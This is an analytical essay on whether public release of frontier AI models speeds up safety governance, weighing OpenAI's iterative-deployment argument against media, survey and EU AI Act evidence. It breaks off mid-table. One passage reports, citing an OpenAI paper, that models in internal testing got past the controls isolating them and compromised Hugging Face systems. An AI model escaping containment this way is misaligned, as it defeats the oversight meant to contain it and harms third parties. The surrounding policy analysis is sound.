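# Does broad public access to frontier AI models speed up safety governance?

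## What is the claim, and what would show that it is true?

Iterative deployment means releasing AI models to the public as they improve, so that developers and society learn from each one before the next arrives. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, made the phrase common and still treats the practice as a central part of its approach to safety. It applies to frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. OpenAI says that releasing them lets people benefit from using them, shows engineers how they fail, and gives governments time to understand the technology and make rules for it.

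The reason about governments is a claim about politics, and it could be false even if the others are true. If it is true, a company that keeps a powerful model to itself may be leaving governments uninformed. Otherwise, the case for rapid release has to rest on other benefits. Safety governance means the rules, institutions and tests meant to prevent serious harm from AI. In a narrower sense, the term covers only severe risks, such as cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of human control over AI systems, so what an advocate is claiming depends a good deal on which sense they mean.

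### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI set out the core of the argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay published in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT came out. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the company's name for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI expects powerful AI to make the world change much faster, and thinks people cope better when such change is gradual. It therefore wants to deploy weaker systems first and let society work out what it wants "while the stakes are relatively low". A gradual transition would also give policymakers time to understand what is happening and "to put regulation in place". OpenAI argues that planning everything beforehand would not work, because most expert predictions about AI have been wrong.

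OpenAI wrote of a gradual transition, and public release is only one way to get one. A developer could also train models in smaller steps and show each of them to governments. The promised benefit is more time, which does not guarantee faster governance, since a legislature could spend three extra years on other issues. The same essay also asks for two things that would inform governments without any release: independent audits before new systems come out and government insight into training runs above a certain scale.

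OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, bases the argument on a theory of how AI progresses. If AGI arrives in one sudden jump, developers can prepare for it only by treating today's systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant. If each system is somewhat more useful than the last, the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI says it used to hold the first view and now holds the second, under which "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

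The argument depends heavily on how much changes between releases. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them minor, and that future systems could differ a lot from their predecessors. The blogger thezvi, in the critique *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, counts several jumps already, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1, and expects the most important ones to come later, when safety methods may stop working just as failures become more dangerous. He accepts that releasing models helps for now, provided that the developer uses the experience partly to find out when to stop. In Stanford eCorner's *Responsible AI Deployment* (2024), OpenAI's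 chief executive, Sam Altman, told students that more capable models would need smaller and more frequent releases, both for safety and for how everyone concerned negotiates the rules, and that OpenAI did not yet know how to do this.

The position has since broadened. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, wrote that society needs time to contend with, understand and integrate each successive level of capability. Two months later Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, compared AI to the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies built seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests around it. Altman has also acknowledged that learning this way does some harm. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his view that the benefits justify it. A Chinese summary of New York Times coverage, 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全*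 (2026), reports that he told the DealBook summit that November that contact with reality is the only way OpenAI knows to make the technology safe. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that the same approach was "reckless experimenting on the public".

OpenAI has never claimed that every model should go to everyone, so it would be unfair to test that version. Its 2023 essay said the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment could shift, and listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's internal rulebook, a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability can't be deployed until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks, and one that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. These rules have had practical effects. *OpenAI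 slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company slowed Astra's development and expanded testing ahead of any release because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities.

By 30 November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman were arguing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. In a commentary with the same title, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The claim worth testing is that public release speeds up safety governance as long as the models are safe enough to release.

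### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI illustrates its change of mind with GPT-2, a language model (a program that learns to predict the next word of a text) that the company announced on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam, so it withheld the full model and published a version about a twelfth of the size. Many academics thought the danger was overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

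The company then released the rest in stages, with a medium-sized version in May, a version about half the full size in August and the whole model in November. Between releases, it shared the larger versions with outside researchers. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* lists four partner institutions and some early findings. In work by partners at Cornell, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Software for detecting machine-written text was accurate in the low to mid 90s percent range, but OpenAI thought a usable detector would need 99.9% or more. Meanwhile, more than five groups had replicated the model. MIT Technology Review reported at the time that OpenAI considered both the staged release and the partnerships worth repeating.

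On its 2025 safety page, OpenAI attributed the "outsized caution" of the GPT-2 release to a belief in sudden jumps. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led the company's policy research, publicly disagreed. Nolan reports that he wrote that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, since OpenAI released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He said none of the caution rested on a belief in sudden jumps. He worried more that treating the concerns about GPT-2 as alarmist would set a burden of proof under which developers "just keep shipping" unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

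The 2019 documents favour Brundage's account of the history. The GPT-2 announcement lists everyday kinds of misuse, describes the decision as an experiment that might be wrong, and does not mention a leap to AGI. The May 2019 update describes staged release as a way to give people time to assess the models, discuss what they mean for society and evaluate the effects of each stage, which is very nearly the later case for iterative deployment. Altman's April 2026 account is closer to these documents. He still calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", but says that it led OpenAI to discover the strategy.

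GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but that does not settle whether the worry was misplaced. The critics had wanted the full model released at once in downloadable form, and nobody could have recalled it if they had been wrong. The caution looks silly only in hindsight, according to thezvi. A good part of what outsiders learned about GPT-2 in 2019 came from selected researchers whom the company had given access to unreleased versions. For governance, this supports releasing models in stages but is much weaker support for opening each stage to the whole public, a distinction OpenAI does not draw.

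### Four claims in one

*Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), submitted to a Senate forum on AI, gives two separate benefits of iterative deployment. The company learns from "observed risk and misuse" and builds protections against it, and society comes to understand AI better and prepares for it. The first can happen without the second. OpenAI's engineers can watch how people use a model and change it within days, while a parliament sees none of the usage records and takes years to pass a law. Developers probably do learn a lot from release, but evidence that they do would not show whether release helps governments act sooner.

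What remains, the governance part, is still several claims:

1. Public access raises attention. More citizens, journalists and officials think about AI than would have done otherwise.
2. Public access brings binding rules sooner. A binding rule is a legal duty in force with a penalty behind it, so guidance, pledges and proposals do not count.
3. Public access brings binding rules *on severe risks* sooner. A law that makes chatbots identify themselves would support the second claim and do nothing for this one.
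4. Public access brings those rules sooner relative to the arrival of dangerous capability. A law that comes a year early is no gain if release has also brought the danger forward by two.

Each claim on the list is harder to satisfy than the one before it, and someone can consistently accept the first and reject all the others. OpenAI's promise of time is closest to the fourth. Opinion polls and crowded hearings are the easiest evidence to find, but they bear mainly on the first.

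### How access is supposed to become law

OpenAI's statements leave the mechanism mostly implicit. Spelled out, it has five links, and each predicts something that one could check.

Public access may speed up safety governance by letting legislators, their staff and their voters try the models themselves. If it does, officials in countries where the models are officially available should have first-hand experience of them earlier than officials elsewhere, and should mention that experience when they explain their positions. The link between access and governance is weak if a demonstration in a committee room would have taught them as much.

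**Salience** is how prominent an issue is to the public and to politicians. If public access raises salience, attention should jump when a model becomes publicly available, not earlier, when the capability first existed or researchers first described it. The increase should also last longer than a news cycle.

**Political demand.** Public attention has to turn into demand for rules, and it may not. After using the same chatbot, one voter may be alarmed while another wants the local school to buy it. If this step holds, support for regulation should rise after people gain access, and they should start to rank it above other concerns. The ranking is the better test, because people can tell a pollster they favour regulation without giving up any other priority. Familiarity could also reduce demand, if people who use a model every day stop finding it frightening.

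Public access could speed up governance by moving AI safety up the political agenda, since ministers and committees have time for only a few issues. If it does, we would expect hearings, bills and new public bodies to cluster after public releases, and their sponsors to cite the public models as a reason. We would also expect these efforts to focus on problems users have run into, which may have little to do with biological weapons.

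If broad public access speeds up safety governance, a binding rule should take effect earlier than it would have through work already under way. This prediction is the hardest to check because laws take years, drafts may predate the model's release, and by the time of the vote the developer has customers who would not want to lose the model.

A claim like this becomes less certain with each step it depends on. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all five held would be about one in three. These figures are invented and the steps are surely not independent, but the example shows why good evidence for an effect on salience is only modest evidence for an effect on law.

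Officials can also become concerned about a model without public access to it. A company can brief a minister, or an accident can alarm them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes one such accident, in which models under internal testing got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Even fear of a model may be enough. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) says that the reaction to Mythos, which the developer Anthropic withheld from the public in 2026, pushed American policy towards tighter control. If such routes work well, public access may speed up governance without being necessary for it.

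### What political science would lead one to expect

The political scientist John Kingdon studied how attention leads to law in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on several years of interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three largely separate streams: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists keep refining, and politics (elections, interest groups and the national mood). When a problem becomes pressing or the politics shift, a "policy window" opens, and someone with a proposal ready can attach it to the problem before the window closes, which often happens quickly.

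On this account, the release of a striking model adds to the problem stream and perhaps the political one, but it doesn't supply policy proposals. If no draft exists, the attention may fade without leading to a law. If the existing draft deals with privacy or copyright, the law passed while the window is open will too. This is one reason to expect that one of the second and third claims may hold without the other. Crediting a release with a law therefore requires evidence of who wrote the text and when.

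Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studies focusing events, one of the things that open policy windows. Under its fairly strict definition, a focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, and it does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm. The harm falls on a particular place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at practically the same time. The book covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Congress had been deadlocked over oil pollution for years when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990.

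ChatGPT's launch fits this definition only in part. It was sudden, and everyone heard of it at once. But it was a product that people liked, it had no victims in any one place, and whatever it revealed about future harm was open to interpretation. So Birkland's theory predicts that a popular release will create less pressure for new laws than an accident would. If legislatures act in response to harm, iterative deployment may speed up governance mainly by causing harm. The harm that Altman accepts would then be less a side effect than part of how deployment speeds up governance.

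The most serious theoretical objection, now called the Collingridge dilemma, is older than either book. David Collingridge described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society can still change it cheaply but does not know what needs changing. By the time the harms are clear, jobs, investments and habits depend on the technology, and controlling it has become slow and expensive. As one example, Collingridge cites an early British royal commission that thought the motor car's worst problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

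That makes the car an awkward comparison for Altman and Pachocki. Societies did develop seatbelts and crash tests, but the United States passed its main federal law on vehicle safety in 1966, which was 58 years after Ford introduced the Model T. By then Americans had arranged their cities around driving.

Iterative deployment addresses the first half of the dilemma, the lack of knowledge, because use shows what needs changing. But use also creates the dependence in the second half, so deployment that informs a government can also make it harder for that government to act. A defender can reply that Collingridge himself advised keeping decisions reversible and correcting mistakes as they appear, and that a developer running a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it overnight. OpenAI's paper on democratic governance proposes rules that would adjust in a similar way, with basic safeguards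 today and stricter ones as capabilities grow. The reply is good on the technology but weaker on the politics, because customers, employers and investors do not give up a product as easily as a developer can switch it off.

### Levels of access

"Release" covers several arrangements, and they differ in what a government can learn from them and in how easily the developer can reverse them.

| Level | Who can use the model | What a government can learn | Can the developer take it back? |
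|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff | What the company discloses or an accident reveals | Yes |
| Restricted access | Chosen companies, researchers or government bodies | Results of its own tests and of partners' research | Yes, if the model stays on the developer's servers |
| Public access | Anyone in a country, officially, through a chatbot, an app or a programming interface | How ordinary people use and misuse the model, and what voters make of it | In principle, at a growing cost |
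| Open weights | Anyone who can download the parameters and run them | Much the same, but without the developer's records of use | No |

One model can have several levels of access at once. In the summer of 2019, the smaller versions of GPT-2 had open weights, but only partners had access to the largest. Access can also be restricted in finer steps. For models whose risks become unacceptable, OpenAI has suggested deploying them in constrained environments, limiting them to trusted users, or releasing tools that the AI has developed instead of the AI itself.

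The levels matter because a fair test of public access compares it with the level just below, since almost anything informs governments better than total secrecy does. A government probably learns a lot from millions of users about public opinion and everyday misuse that it could not learn from a good testing team with restricted access, but perhaps not much about technical danger. The evidence also depends on who has access. In *Locked Down*, an essay on AI policy, Leicht points out that the most alarming evidence has come from Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute because they are the ones with models above a certain level of danger. Leicht warns against taking this as an argument for broad release, since careless and malicious users have not yet had access to these models.

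### Measuring the delay

To test whether governance comes sooner, we need to measure the time from a capability's appearance to the first binding rule on it. Recognition lag is the time until a government first formally acknowledges the capability, and response lag is the time from that acknowledgement to the rule.

For example, OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019 that GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs on demand. In June 2019 the company testified in Congress about synthetic media, including synthetic text, according to the timeline in OpenAI's follow-up report. If a congressional hearing counts as acknowledgement, the recognition lag was about four months. The response lag was much longer. When ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, more than forty months after the hearing, Congress had still put no binding duty on the makers of text generators.

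Congress heard about GPT-2 when the public had only the two smallest versions, and then did not legislate. This is only one case, and the hearing dealt mainly with fake video, but here the recognition lag was short and the response lag was long. Public access could plausibly shorten the recognition lag without changing the response lag, which takes years. If Collingridge is right about dependence, access could even lengthen the response lag. Adding the two lags together would hide these separate effects.

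### The history that nobody can observe

Suppose a government has a binding rule in force at date *T*₁, after a public release, and would have had the same rule at date *T*₀ without the release. The release then brought the rule forward by *T*₀ − *T*₁. We can look up *T*₁ but not *T*₀, because *T*₀ belongs to a history that did not happen. This is the central difficulty, and it is why a law passed after ChatGPT's release is weak evidence that the release sped it up. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT, so for some of that law *T*₀ may be very close to *T*₁, or even earlier.

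"Without the release" is also ambiguous. It could mean that no company ever offered the public a capable chatbot, which is hard to imagine. It could mean that OpenAI held back and a rival launched something similar a few months later, in which case OpenAI's decision moved the date by a few months at most. Or it could mean that developers gave governments and researchers restricted access instead. This last alternative matters most for policy because a developer or regulator could choose it today.

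Without *T*₀, researchers have to use stand-ins, all of which have flaws. Comparing the same country before and after a release mixes up the effect of access with the effect of better models, which kept arriving at the same time. Comparing countries with and without official access is hard because they differ in much else, starting with how they make law. Officials who cannot open ChatGPT can also read about it and watch local companies hurry to copy it, which would make access look less important than it was.

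Models that developers withhold seem to be the cleanest test, because they show how governments respond to a capability the public can't use, although every such case since 2022 came after ChatGPT was widely known. If a government acts quickly on a withheld model in 2026, public access to that model was not necessary, but officials may still have learned what to fear from earlier releases.

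## Did ChatGPT's release raise attention to AI and support for regulating it?

Attention to AI rose steeply after ChatGPT's launch and stayed high. Support for regulating AI also rose, at least among American local officials, though many other events in those months could also explain the increase. It is much less clear that using ChatGPT made people want rules. The surveys are slight evidence against this, since frequent users tend to want a little less restraint on AI than other people do.

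### The press

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mention AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months on either side of ChatGPT's launch. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a bit more than sixfold (the paper's abstract gives a tenfold rise, which these averages don't support). The increase began around the time of the launch, and Google searches for AI rose sharply with it. At most of the sites, between half and three quarters of the later articles mentioned ChatGPT. The rest mentioned AI but not ChatGPT, so the launch seems to have made editors more interested in AI in general.

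Some of the increase may have arisen because the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the sample date from before the launch, which seems low. But such a bias would have to be very large to produce a sixfold rise, and it would not explain why the rise started when it did.

The tone of coverage also changed. The share of articles with some language of danger or risk rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Because coverage also grew, the number of such articles rose from roughly 50 a month before the launch to 377 after. Two annotators also read 200 sentences containing such language from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the launch and about two thirds of those from after. Many of the new worries concerned fraud and cheating in schools. The share of sentences about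 broad or unspecified threats from AI roughly doubled. Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT caused any of this, but I know of no other explanation that fits the timing of the increase in coverage as well.

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 opinion articles that mentioned AI, of which 74 were really about it. The number of these articles grew quickly from January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. Academics wrote 31 of the 74, people in business 15 and politicians 14. Eleven articles made arguments about long-term risks, such as threats to humanity's existence, but none of those were by politicians. Most of the politicians' articles made no argument about risk.

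The sample is small and comes from one country, and Swedish politicians had a reason to stay quiet because the European Union was already writing the law. Still, the result fits Kingdon's account of specialists who keep their ideas ready until the public pays attention. The academics already knew about language models before ChatGPT, and its release gave them readers.

### Parliaments and bills

Legislators kept discussing AI after the initial news coverage of ChatGPT. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) covers about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments. The share that mentioned AI, automation or related technologies rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026, and a growing share of those speeches were about work. More than three years after ChatGPT's release, over 98% of speeches still did not mention the subject. The data begin in January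 2023, after the release, so they cannot show whether attention jumped from an earlier level.

Counts of AI bills are available from before ChatGPT's release. According to figures compiled in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), members of the US Congress introduced 88 AI-related bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, 440% more than the year before, which implies about 35 in 2022.

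The legislative calendar explains part of the increase. A new Congress began in January 2023, and members usually introduce more bills in the first year of a Congress than in the second. A few state legislatures, including Texas's, hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. I would therefore treat the doubling in Congress as weak evidence, but the more than fivefold increase in the states is too large for the calendar alone to explain. Introducing a bill also takes little effort, and only 14 of the state bills became law in 2023.

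### The survey of local officials

Hatz and colleagues mainly studied the views of local politicians. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that surveys American officials, drew random samples of people elected to county, municipal and township governments. The first wave, in spring 2022, received 524 responses, and the second, in May and June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's launch, received 504. Both waves asked whether respondents agreed that "AI should be regulated by the government".

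| Officials who agreed | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% | +18 points |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% | +25 points |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% | +9 points |

Chance is unlikely to explain the overall rise, because with samples of this size it would rarely move the total by more than about six points. The second sample also contained slightly more Republicans (59%, against 55% in the first), which should have lowered support. The rise remained significant after the researchers adjusted for party, age, education and other characteristics. It is less certain that support rose more among Republicans, because the difference between the parties' increases was not statistically significant in that analysis.

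The researchers found no significant change in how officials expected AI to affect jobs, democracy or security over the coming decades, or in their support for any specific policy, including rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. The study could have missed smaller shifts in policy support, because each official saw only five of the fifteen policy questions. However, the share of officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

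So the officials' support for regulation in general rose sharply, but their support for any particular rule did not rise measurably. That is weak political demand. Nobody asked them to rank AI against roads or policing, and across the two waves more than half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. They also don't write federal law, although local rules sometimes spread to higher levels of government, as Seattle's AI guidelines did to the state of Washington.

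### What a before-and-after comparison can show

Support among local officials was 18 points higher in the second survey wave, but attributing that difference to ChatGPT assumes that support would otherwise have stayed at 56%. A single wave before the launch can't show whether support was already climbing. The two waves also questioned different people, so they can't be used to identify who changed their minds. A comparison group would help, but every official surveyed lived in a country where anyone could use ChatGPT. Hatz and colleagues write that they "cannot rule out other simultaneous influences", while noting that many analysts credit ChatGPT with the surge in regulation.

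Polls of the general public supply some of the missing trend. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2021. The figure was 38% in December 2022, about two weeks after the launch, then 52% in August 2023 and again in June 2026. Pew asked about concern, not regulation, but the timing suggests that something in the first half of 2023 or soon after changed people's minds. A slow trend already under way would not explain why concern barely changed between 2021 and December 2022 and then rose sharply within eight months.

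### Other causes in the same months

Other events may also have raised attention to AI and support for regulating it. Between the two waves of the officials' survey, companies also released the image generator Stable Diffusion and the chatbots Bing Chat and Bard. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model, on 14 March 2023. The following week the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by AI researchers and company heads, that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Bruinsma and colleagues report that much of the media attention then turned to long-term risks and human extinction.

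More warnings followed in May. Early that month Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind these models, left Google and began speaking publicly about the dangers. On 30 May, while the second wave of the officials' survey was under way, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Officials who answered the survey in June could have been reacting to any of this.

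Press coverage of AI took off more than three months before GPT-4 and the letter, so neither could have started the rise. But the officials were surveyed only once before all of these events and once after most of them, so no statistical adjustment can determine how much each event contributed to the 18-point change in their support for regulation.

How much this matters depends on whether the other events were separate from public access. GPT-4 was itself released to the public, through paid ChatGPT subscriptions, so crediting it would weaken the case that one product made the difference but barely change the case that public access did. It is less clear whether the experts' warnings were separate. If experts spoke up because of ChatGPT, or newspapers listened to them because of it, then the warnings were one of the ways the release had an effect. There are some signs of this. A Swedish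 opinion article of 18 February 2023, a month before the letter, already accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette and argued that techniques like ChatGPT's were a small step from AGI.

Some researchers had been warning about advanced AI for many years before ChatGPT's release, and company heads could have signed a statement about models that only their own staff had seen. ChatGPT most plausibly drew public attention to arguments that experts were already making. The 2023 surveys cannot show whether a frightening private demonstration could have drawn the same attention.

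### Does using AI make a person favour regulation?

If public access raises support for regulation by letting people try the models, users should want rules more than non-users do, or at least come to want them more over time. Most of the evidence comes from surveys that question people only once. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) explains that such data cannot separate an effect of use on attitudes from an effect of attitudes on use. For example, people who already like AI are more likely to use a chatbot.

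*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. People with more exposure to AI were somewhat less supportive of slowing its development. After adjustment for age, income and similar traits, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with 0.16 standard deviations less support. Exposure was not clearly associated with support for banning the most advanced AI. The link between exposure and support for a slowdown disappeared when the researchers also adjusted for trust in government, in AI companies and in the technology.

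People with more exposure to AI also trusted it considerably more, and people who trusted AI wanted less restraint. Using AI may build trust, which then reduces the wish for regulation. If so, adjusting for trust removes a real effect of use. It is also possible that trusting people simply use AI more, and that use itself has no effect. The survey fits both explanations, so it doesn't show that exposure does nothing. Under either explanation, using AI does not increase support for restraint.

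Later polls show a similar lean among heavy users. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a Morning Consult poll on whose judgement about AI regulation people trusted more. Overall, 34% chose their member of Congress and 26% chose an AI company's chief executive, with the rest unsure. Among the 18% who used AI several times a day (about 270 people), 44% chose the chief executive and 34% chose their member of Congress. Washington AI Network presented the results at its gala, whose sponsors included AI companies. On a much narrower question, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found that people who used generative AI more were more opposed to banning AI systems with experiences of their own.

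However, using AI does not seem to make people relaxed about it. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, a Rutgers survey from the summer of 2026, found that 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, yet 48% of those under 30 expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Age groups differ in other ways, such as how much of their working lives AI could still disrupt, so this is not evidence that using AI causes pessimism.

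Declining confidence in government may hold back demand for AI rules even while concern about AI stays high. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. In the 2023 survey, people who trusted government less were also less supportive of slowing AI down.

### Knowledge and perceived risk

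In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the largest recent study of who supports regulation, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.28 on a scale from 1 to 7, and above the midpoint in every country. Support was higher among people who saw AI as a risk and those who correctly answered three factual questions about it. Older, richer and more educated people were also more supportive, while political ideology and trust in technology firms made no significant difference.

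These are again correlations, from a part of the analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance, and they did not test personal use as a factor. The country averages give little support to the idea that access to ChatGPT in particular matters. China, where OpenAI has never officially offered it, had the highest average of the seven, at 5.59. But Chinese respondents also rated every regulatory proposal in the survey higher, probably because of how they use such scales. They also have chatbots of their own.

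Using a chatbot does not appear to teach people much about AI, so public access may do little to build support for regulation through knowledge, even if knowledge does make people favour it. When Rutgers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right, compared with an average of 48% for everyone. Yet 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. The two surveys tested different facts, so the comparison is loose, but it still suggests that people learn about AI's risks mostly from sources other than chatbots.

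### Use or news about use?

A rough calculation gives the most that personal use of ChatGPT could have raised support for regulation in the officials' survey. In 2023, 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Suppose local officials had used it at the same rate, and that 44% of those users did not yet favour regulation, the same share as among all officials. If every one of those doubters had changed their mind after trying ChatGPT, and nobody else had, overall support would have risen by 0.18 × 0.44, or about 8 points. It rose by 18 points. For personal use to explain the whole rise, at least 41% of the officials would have had to try ChatGPT, even if every doubter who tried it changed their mind. Most of the officials were around 60 or older, so such widespread early use is unlikely, and news and conversation must have caused much of the rise.

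Experiments confirm that information about AI can raise support for regulating it, even without people using it. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports that people who received information about deceptive uses of AI in elections were more supportive of stopping AI development altogether than a control group. They also favoured stricter oversight of AI in elections and prioritising safety over innovation. Because the researchers controlled who received the information, they could show that it caused these differences. However, the information was alarming, while much of the coverage of ChatGPT was more positive.

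The data since 2023 also show no sign that using chatbots in itself greatly increased concern about AI. The share of American adults who use ChatGPT grew from 18% to 44% between 2023 and 2026, though Pew changed the wording of the question somewhat. Concern was 52% in both years. If trying a chatbot made people uneasy, concern should have risen as tens of millions more people tried one. However, opposite effects could have cancelled out, with new users growing more comfortable while the news grew worse.

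A defender of public release can accept all this and still argue that journalists wrote about ChatGPT because they and their readers could try it. On this view, a claim that anyone can check at home is more convincing than a company's account of a model in its laboratory, so a minority of users was enough to make the news credible to everyone else. The surveys cannot test this argument, and some don't separate encountering AI from hearing about it. The exposure measure in Bullock and colleagues, for example, averages how often people encounter AI systems with how often they encounter news and stories about them. A better study would give chatbots to a random half of a group of non-users and ask everyone in the group about regulation some months later. Suitable participants are becoming harder to find, since by May 2026 only a third of Americans had never used a chatbot.

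## Did ChatGPT bring forward the rules of 2023 and 2024?

ChatGPT probably did not bring forward the largest of these rules, the European Union's AI Act. Negotiators reached a deal at about the time they had hoped to before ChatGPT came out, although the law they agreed on was considerably tougher on models like the one behind ChatGPT. Italy, the United States and the United Kingdom probably acted sooner because of the release. But Italy's order concerned privacy, most of what the American government obtained from companies was voluntary, and Britain founded an institute without passing a law.

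People in the United States, Britain and the EU could use ChatGPT from the start, so differences in access can't explain why some of these governments moved faster than others. Better evidence comes from comparing the dates of the rules with earlier plans, and from what officials have since said about their reasons.

### The AI Act before ChatGPT

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, was working on AI long before chatbots became popular. In 2018 it brought together 52 academics, computer scientists and lawyers, who made 33 recommendations the next year, according to a syndicated report in the Deccan Herald in December 2023. The Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated AI by its use, with strict duties for software that screens job applicants and none for spam filters. A general-purpose model had no clear place in the draft because it can do both jobs and its maker doesn't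 decide which one it is used for.

Specialists noticed the gap early. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who advised the Commission, objected in 20 pages of comments on a draft that any use missing from its high-risk list would escape regulation. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) recalls that the Future of Life Institute and others warned in a public consultation in August 2021 that the proposal did not address general-purpose AI. Risto Uuk works for the institute and helped shape the provisions, so he has a reason to stress how early the warning came, but the legislative record supports him. Slovenia, which chaired the Council of the EU (where national governments negotiate laws) in late 2021, suggested that general-purpose AI might need separate treatment, and France proposed such treatment in 2022.

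On 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch, the Council adopted its version of the Act. It contained a new title on general-purpose AI, as Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement* records. The vote ended months of internal negotiation, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022), so ChatGPT can't have inspired the text.

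The Council was cautious in its version, however. It accepted that some duties for high-risk systems should extend to general-purpose ones, but left the Commission to work out the details later. In May 2023, Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members who led the Act through the European Parliament, said in Table.Media's *AI rapporteur* (2023) that in the previous autumn the Council had still thought it too early to regulate models like ChatGPT, and that reality had changed since.

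Tudorache's own emphasis seems to have changed too. On 19 September 2022, he told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that responsibility would fall on whichever company gave a piece of AI a risky purpose, while a firm that had only written the underlying code would be "regulation free" (*The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragos Tudorache*). Thirteen months later, he told Fleming-Jones (2023), in *EU AI Act nearing agreement despite three key roadblocks*, that Parliament wanted stringent obligations on the most powerful models themselves. According to the Deccan Herald's report, he was arguing even before ChatGPT's launch that the law must cover such models. Both accounts can be true, since his example in September 2022 was code that had not yet been trained on data. But the law he described then clearly did not centre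 on the makers of large models.

### Did ChatGPT speed up the Act or slow it down?

The September 2022 interview is also the best available evidence of *T*₀, the date the rule would have arrived without ChatGPT's release. In it, ten weeks before the launch, Tudorache gave the timetable he expected.

| Stage | Tudorache's timetable, September 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
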